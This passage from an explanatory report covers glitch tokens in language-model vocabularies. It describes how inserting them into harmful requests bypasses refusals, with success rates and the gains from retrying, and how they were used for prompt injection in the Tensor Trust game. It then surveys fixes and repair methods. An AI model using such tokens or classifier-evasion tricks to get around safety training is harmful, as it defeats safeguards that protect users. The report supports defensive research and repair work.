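The results after repair suggest the same thing. After GlitchEdit was applied, the unsafe rate was 2.87% in the earlier test and 8.8% in the later one, even though the earlier test started from a much higher rate. This would be expected if the earlier test concentrated on tokens that caused severe failures and that GlitchEdit could repair, while the later test included many tokens it could not repair.

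The definition of "unsafe" may matter just as much. A study can count every answer that isn't a refusal, or only those that contain harmful content. vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, the documentation for a tool that searches for adversarial prompts, describes a test of 22 anomalous tokens on two very small Qwen2.5 models. When placed before a harmful request, 20 of the tokens prevented a refusal. That is a 91% success rate if every non-refusal counts, but the models gave no harmful answers, only a useless multilingual jumble of words. This is weak evidence about larger models.

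The limit on output length could also have lowered the later figure. Tang and colleagues limited each output to 64 tokens, roughly 50 English words, so an answer that became dangerous only after that point would have passed as safe. A longer limit might raise the rate, but it could also lower it if some models began to comply and then stopped.

These explanations are compatible, and the choice of tokens probably matters most. For a randomly chosen glitch token, 23.4% is the better estimate. An attacker who can test tokens in advance would presumably do better, but the 96.36% figure doesn't reliably show how much better.

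### Garbled copying and broken output

Garbled copying is far more common than unsafe answers. For *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues also tested 2,000 random glitch tokens on each of five models in three everyday tasks. The models correctly copied a sentence containing the token 39.5% of the time, gave a relevant answer about something whose name contained the token 43.7% of the time, and correctly used the token as a name in computer code 52.6% of the time. Of the tokens tested, 70.7% caused a failure in at least one task. After the GlitchPatch repair, the three success rates rose to 65.7%, 69.3% and 68.3%. The models still failed about a third of the time, partly because some tokens remained unrepaired and perhaps because the tasks are difficult even with ordinary words.

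An attacker could in principle exploit such errors by giving a product or software package a name that an assistant would misreport. Other programs might then act on the wrong name, but the attacker would have little control over what the model wrote instead. These experiments measured accidental failures and involved no attacker.

The evidence on runaway or cut-off output is even weaker. Tang and colleagues cite a 2026 bug report about ChatGPT 6 repeating a token endlessly as a sign that glitch tokens persist in current models. But a loop can have many causes, and a single report does not show that an attacker could trigger it at will. Their own safety test could not have detected runaway output because it stopped every answer at 64 tokens.

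In Tensor Trust, OpenAI's service often returned an error partway through a reply when GPT-3.5 Turbo tried to write out the text of the marker that ends a chat message. This error could be used to stop an attacker from submitting an attack at all. Toyer and colleagues suggest that some part of OpenAI's software confused the text with the real control token. If so, a glitch token did not cause the cut-off replies.

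### Is the attack now minor?

Some security tools treat glitch tokens as a low priority. The scanner garak, which probes language models for weaknesses, includes a test with 100 possible glitch tokens, but the test is off by default. Another tool, vauban, has an option to exclude glitch tokens from its automated attacks, because a token that makes the model produce gibberish wastes a step of the search. *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026) still lists glitch tokens among the ways to attack a tokenizer, along with invisible Unicode characters and TokenBreak, a technique for getting text past security classifiers.

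Attackers have also had easier options from the start. In Tensor Trust, successful attacks that simply asked for what the player wanted outnumbered the "artisanlib" group by more than four to one. When Toyer and colleagues looked for real applications to test, they could usually override the developer's instructions easily, without a sophisticated strategy. An attacker with a copy of an open model can also remove its safety training altogether.

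The attack is still hard to dismiss, because in the 2026 results a recent model, Qwen3.8-27B, gave unsafe output for more than a fifth of the requests containing a random glitch token. An attacker can also try several tokens. If each attempt had an independent 22% chance of success, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 71% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again, but a few retries could still make success much more likely.

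"Minor" is therefore a fair description of glitch tokens as a tool for prompt injection, where the only substantial evidence comes from one 2023 model in one game. The description fits jailbreaking less well. The effect on open models appears real and fairly large, but it is unclear whether glitch tokens outperform ordinary jailbreaks, because neither of the 2026 safety results compares the two on the same requests. The evidence on commercial models is weaker and comes mainly from the transfer that Tang and colleagues reported earlier in the year, since *GlitchPatch* tested only open models.

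## What tokenizer changes and repairs have removed

Developers can deal with glitch tokens by replacing the vocabulary, changing the model, or splitting the input differently so that the model never receives the glitch token. OpenAI almost certainly fixed " SolidGoldMagikarp" by changing the vocabulary. Researchers have developed the other two approaches since then, mainly on open models.

### The ChatGPT fix of February 2023

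On February 14, 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) added a note to their first report saying that ChatGPT appeared to be patched. OpenAI's playground, a web page for trying out models, still produced very strange behavior, particularly with the davinci-instruct model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* had announced an update the day before. Free users got an updated model so that the service could handle more people, and paying users moved to a faster version called "Turbo".

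About two weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* announced that developers could use gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken*, which lists each model's vocabulary, gpt-3.5-turbo uses a newer vocabulary than GPT-3.

| Vocabulary | OpenAI models in early 2023 | " SolidGoldMagikarp" |
|---|---|---|
| r50k_base | GPT-2 and GPT-3 models such as davinci | One token |
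| p50k_base | text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003, Codex | One token |
| cl100k_base | gpt-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 | Five tokens |

The guide does not list the original ChatGPT, which probably shared a vocabulary with text-davinci-003. In the thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (February 2, 2023), one user reported that both models answered "distribute" very reliably, and another noted that " SolidGoldMagikarp" had remained a single token since GPT-2. In cl100k_base, the string becomes " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp", which are all common enough for a model to handle.

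Most likely, then, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's model with a faster and cheaper one, and the new model's tokenizer happened not to have the token. This is an inference from the dates. A filter for known strings could also have fixed ChatGPT, but *SmartyHeaderCode*, a forum post from a couple of months later, reports that almost all of the old glitch tokens had stopped causing trouble in the newer models. The new vocabulary explains this without a filter, and it also explains why the playground's older models, which kept the old vocabulary, still failed.

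### New vocabularies, new glitch tokens

The new vocabulary had glitch tokens of its own. *SmartyHeaderCode* describes a search through the last 2,000 or so entries of cl100k_base, limited to strings of Roman letters and spaces. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had serious trouble repeating three of them: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and "davidjl". GPT-4 mostly responded as if the string were not there, while GPT-3.5 tended to invent a meaning. The models could repeat many names from computer code, such as "edTextBox", but sometimes misspelled them when listing the letters.

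Of the three, only "davidjl" had also been a glitch token in the old vocabulary. Willison gives its ID as 23,282, which is probably its old ID, since the search found the token near the end of the new vocabulary. BPE adds the most frequent strings first, so the username seems to have only just made it into cl100k_base.

Waligóra (2024) searched the same vocabulary in *AnomaLLMy*, using only OpenAI's paid interface. He looked for tokens that leave the model with low confidence in a one-token answer and found 413 major and 65 minor anomalies, about 0.5% of the vocabulary.

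Land and Bartolo found that all of OpenAI's models older than GPT-4o mishandled many under-trained tokens from the cl100k_base vocabulary. OpenAI changed vocabularies again with GPT-4o, but the larger replacement, o200k_base, had new under-trained tokens, including several that apparently came from Chinese advertisements and one that seemed to make the model end its answer. The GPT-5 series still uses o200k_base, according to the documentation of *tiktoken-rs*, a token-counting library. These tokens therefore remain in the vocabulary, although the newer models may have learned to handle them.

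Land and Bartolo confirmed some problem tokens in Anthropic's Claude 2.1, but none of them worked on the Claude 3 models, which appear to have a different tokenizer. They had found the candidate tokens in a public tokenizer for Claude 2, so their result is weak evidence about whether Claude 3 had new glitch tokens of its own.

A new vocabulary can also carry over problems from the one it extends. Alibaba extended cl100k_base to more than 150,000 tokens for its Qwen models, and Meta added 28,000 tokens to it for Llama 3. Both new vocabularies kept many entries that were under-trained in other models. In one Qwen1.5 model, Land and Bartolo confirmed that 2,450 of the 2,966 candidate tokens they tested were under-trained.

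Later sightings vary in quality. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) describes an exploration of two Chinese models with a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. When told to repeat " Nameeee", they wrongly treated it as an emoji or a mathematical expression. *GlitchPatch*, by Tang and colleagues, also cites sightings in GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5, three newer commercial models. The GPT-6 sighting is the bug report about endless repetition. For Opus 5, the paper cites a 2026 forum post by the user Hruss, *Opus 5 glitch text*, but gives no details, and a model can produce strange text for many reasons. For GPT-5, it cites fi-le's analysis of gpt-oss. These open models use a variant of the GPT-5 vocabulary, so GPT-5 could plausibly share under-trained tokens with them, but a short embedding in gpt-oss does not show that GPT-5 mishandles the token.

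### How many glitch tokens remain

The most recent full counts come from *GlitchPatch*, which tested every vocabulary entry in ten open models. Depending on the model, between 11.86% and 19.50% of entries failed at least one of the three tests (repetition, spelling and length). On average, 14.88% failed at least one test, and about 8.1% failed the repetition test.

| Model | Vocabulary size | Failed repetition | Failed any test |
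|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 9.6% | 19.50% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 262,144 | 9.0% | 18.42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 17.17% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 8.6% | 15.80% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 7.4% | 14.20% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.75% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 13.20% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 7.0% | 12.50% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 7.8% | 12.38% |
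| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.86% |

These rates, even for repetition alone, are far above the 0.1–1% that Land and Bartolo usually found. Llama 2 shows how much the criterion matters. *GlitchProber* counted every token that the 7-billion-parameter chat model failed to repeat exactly, and found 6,425 in a vocabulary of 32,000, or 20%. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 in a Llama 2 model of the same size. They tested only the 639 most suspicious tokens, but they confirmed so few of those that most of the gap must come from their stricter rule. The high rates therefore do not mean that a seventh of a modern vocabulary behaves like " SolidGoldMagikarp".

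Ordinary text also contains few of these tokens. Tang and colleagues checked four standard benchmarks and found a glitch token in 1.9% of test items on average, and in 7.6% of those in a programming benchmark. Their repair changed the input for 489 items but changed whether the model answered correctly in only seven.

The glitch rate is the share of vocabulary entries that fail a test, not the share of attacks that succeed. An attacker needs only one entry with a useful effect, and can choose one that is rare in normal text. Mistral-7B has the highest glitch rate in the table but the fewest glitch tokens, 6,240, because its vocabulary is small. Llama-3.1-70B has a slightly higher glitch rate than Qwen3.8-27B, but it gave fewer unsafe answers when researchers put random glitch tokens in harmful requests.

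### Prevention

Developers can avoid many under-trained tokens by building the tokenizer on data that resembles the model's training data, as the low count for GPT-NeoX suggests. Land and Bartolo add that developers should process text identically when they build the tokenizer, train the model and run it. The vocabulary of Yi, a Chinese-English model, contains entries such as "nConsequently", possibly because a processing error removed the backslash from "\n", the code for a line break, and left the "n" attached to the next word.

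They also recommend converting every vocabulary entry to text and back to check that the same entry comes back. This reveals tokens that no normal text can produce, such as more than 1,400 emoji tokens that Cohere added by hand to its Command R models. Such tokens waste space, but an attacker who can only submit text cannot use them. A short trial training run can reveal under-trained tokens before the expensive main run. Developers could also limit how much a single document can contribute to a merge, which might have kept the dummy Latin out of StarCoder2's vocabulary.

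Developers could also prune the vocabulary before training by counting how often each token occurs in the model's training data and removing the rarest, which would free space for more useful tokens. However, some unused tokens are deliberate spares for later fine-tuning. Others are intermediate steps in forming longer, common tokens, and removing them has side effects.

### Deleting a merge rule

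*GlitchPatch* tested a form of pruning on models that were already trained. The tokenizer stores each BPE merge as a rule, so deleting the last rule for a glitch token splits the string into two shorter tokens, which may be well trained.

Deleting the rule that builds a glitch token can also break other tokens that depend on it. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token and "Infrastructure" is a normal one, but the tokenizer has to build "rastructure" before it can build "Infrastructure". Deleting the rule for "rastructure" therefore also splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model then fails the tests on a word it previously handled.

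Tang and colleagues deleted the last merge rule of every glitch token in Llama-3.1-8B. This fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones. Because the model has almost five times as many normal tokens as glitch tokens, the deletions broke more tokens (about 10,300) than they fixed (about 8,100), and the glitch rate rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen3.8-27B, the deletions fixed 40.73% of the glitch tokens, but the glitch rate still rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

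Deleting more rules, which broke strings into smaller pieces, damaged normal tokens more without consistently fixing more glitch tokens. A repair that changes how strings are split therefore has to leave normal words alone and probably has to treat each glitch token separately.

### Four ways to repair a finished model

GlitchProber changes a model's internal activity while the model runs. Glitch tokens produce unusual values in the middle layers, and in Llama 2 the differences were largest from about the 19th of 32 layers onward. The method records the range of values that normal tokens produce, then moves abnormal values closer to that range. This can reduce the disruption, but it doesn't give the model the missing information about the string's contents, which may explain why many tokens still fail.

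GlitchEdit changes a glitch token's embedding. The version used for the *GlitchPatch* comparison mixes it with the embeddings of one to ten nearby normal tokens, tries different proportions, and keeps the original if no mixture passes its tests. The method requires no training and does not slow the model down afterward, but in models with tied embeddings, the edit also changes how the model predicts the token.

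*GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adjust a model by training relatively few new parameters. The add-on increases the number of parameters by less than 0.1%. A gate switches the add-on on only when the input contains a glitch token it was trained to repair.

GlitchPatch leaves the model and its tokenizer unchanged and edits the list of token IDs between them. For each known glitch token, it looks for other sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same text. It is not limited to the pieces that BPE would use. A quick estimate narrows the options to eight, which then have to pass one repetition, one spelling and one length test. GlitchPatch scores the splits that pass on 12 further prompts:

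U = N_fix / m − κ · N_reg / m₊ − λ · Δ / B

Here m is the number of prompts (12), and m₊ is the number that the model passed with the original token. N_fix counts the failures that the new split corrects, N_reg counts the new failures it causes, and Δ is the number of extra tokens it uses, up to a limit B of 8. The default weights are κ = 2 and λ = 0.02, so new failures lower the score much more than extra tokens do. GlitchPatch selects the split with the highest score if that score is above 0.05.

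For example, suppose a model passes 6 of the 12 prompts with the original token, and a split into three tokens corrects 5 failures but causes 1 new one. The score is 5/12 − 2/6 − 0.005, or about 0.08, so the split qualifies. A second new failure would make the score negative. The best split must also pass four final prompts before it enters a lookup table. When the model is in use, the program replaces any glitch token listed in the table with its split.

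### Comparing the repairs

Tang and colleagues ran all four methods on the same ten models. The table shows averages, except for the number of normal tokens broken, which is a total out of nearly 1.6 million.

| Method | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Preparation time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 382 | 2.19 hours | About 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 182 | 4.28 hours | None |
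| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 713 | 10.41 hours | About 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 0 | 0.89 hours | Under 0.1% |

The preparation times are for eight A100 data-center chips. GlitchPatch's delay is an average that assumes one request in ten contains a token from its table. For those requests alone, the delay was 0.33–0.71% in the three models measured. Its count of broken tokens is zero because it never replaces a normal token. The other methods also had small side effects. GlitchProber affected surrounding text the most, lowering accuracy on questions about neighboring words by 0.7 percentage points.

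GlitchPatch reduced the mean glitch rate from 14.88% to 2.27% but left almost 40,000 glitch tokens across the ten models. In Qwen3.8-27B, 3,681 of the original 29,451 remained. For 1,473 of these, the vocabulary had no usable alternative because the token was a single byte or another short basic unit. Most of the others had an alternative split, but it did not improve the model's answers enough. The method also cannot repair undetected glitch tokens, or failures in what the model writes rather than what it reads. Developers have to rebuild the table whenever they change the tokenizer or the model's weights, for example after fine-tuning.

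This comparison comes from GlitchPatch's developers, and the older methods did much better in their original papers. GlitchProber's average repair rate was 50.06% on five models, and GlitchCleaner's was 86.88%, slightly above GlitchPatch's 85.10%. GlitchProber's developers identified glitch tokens with a repetition test, but this does not fully explain the gap, because GlitchProber fixed 22.9% of tokens when Tang and colleagues counted only those that failed repetition. The choice of models or the way Tang and colleagues adapted the older methods may have mattered more.

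The ranking is still fairly credible. It was the same under all three definitions of a glitch token, and it placed GlitchEdit third even though largely the same team had developed it. But fixing more tokens does not always make a model safer. GlitchEdit fixed fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but reduced unsafe answers more.

There seems to be no public evidence that any provider has deployed one of these repairs, although GlitchProber's developers reported their findings to the companies whose models they tested, and Tang and colleagues notified nine providers. In the clearest documented response, Google's Gemma team corrected Gemma's tokenizer after Land and Bartolo reported that it was splitting HTML tags that had their own tokens.
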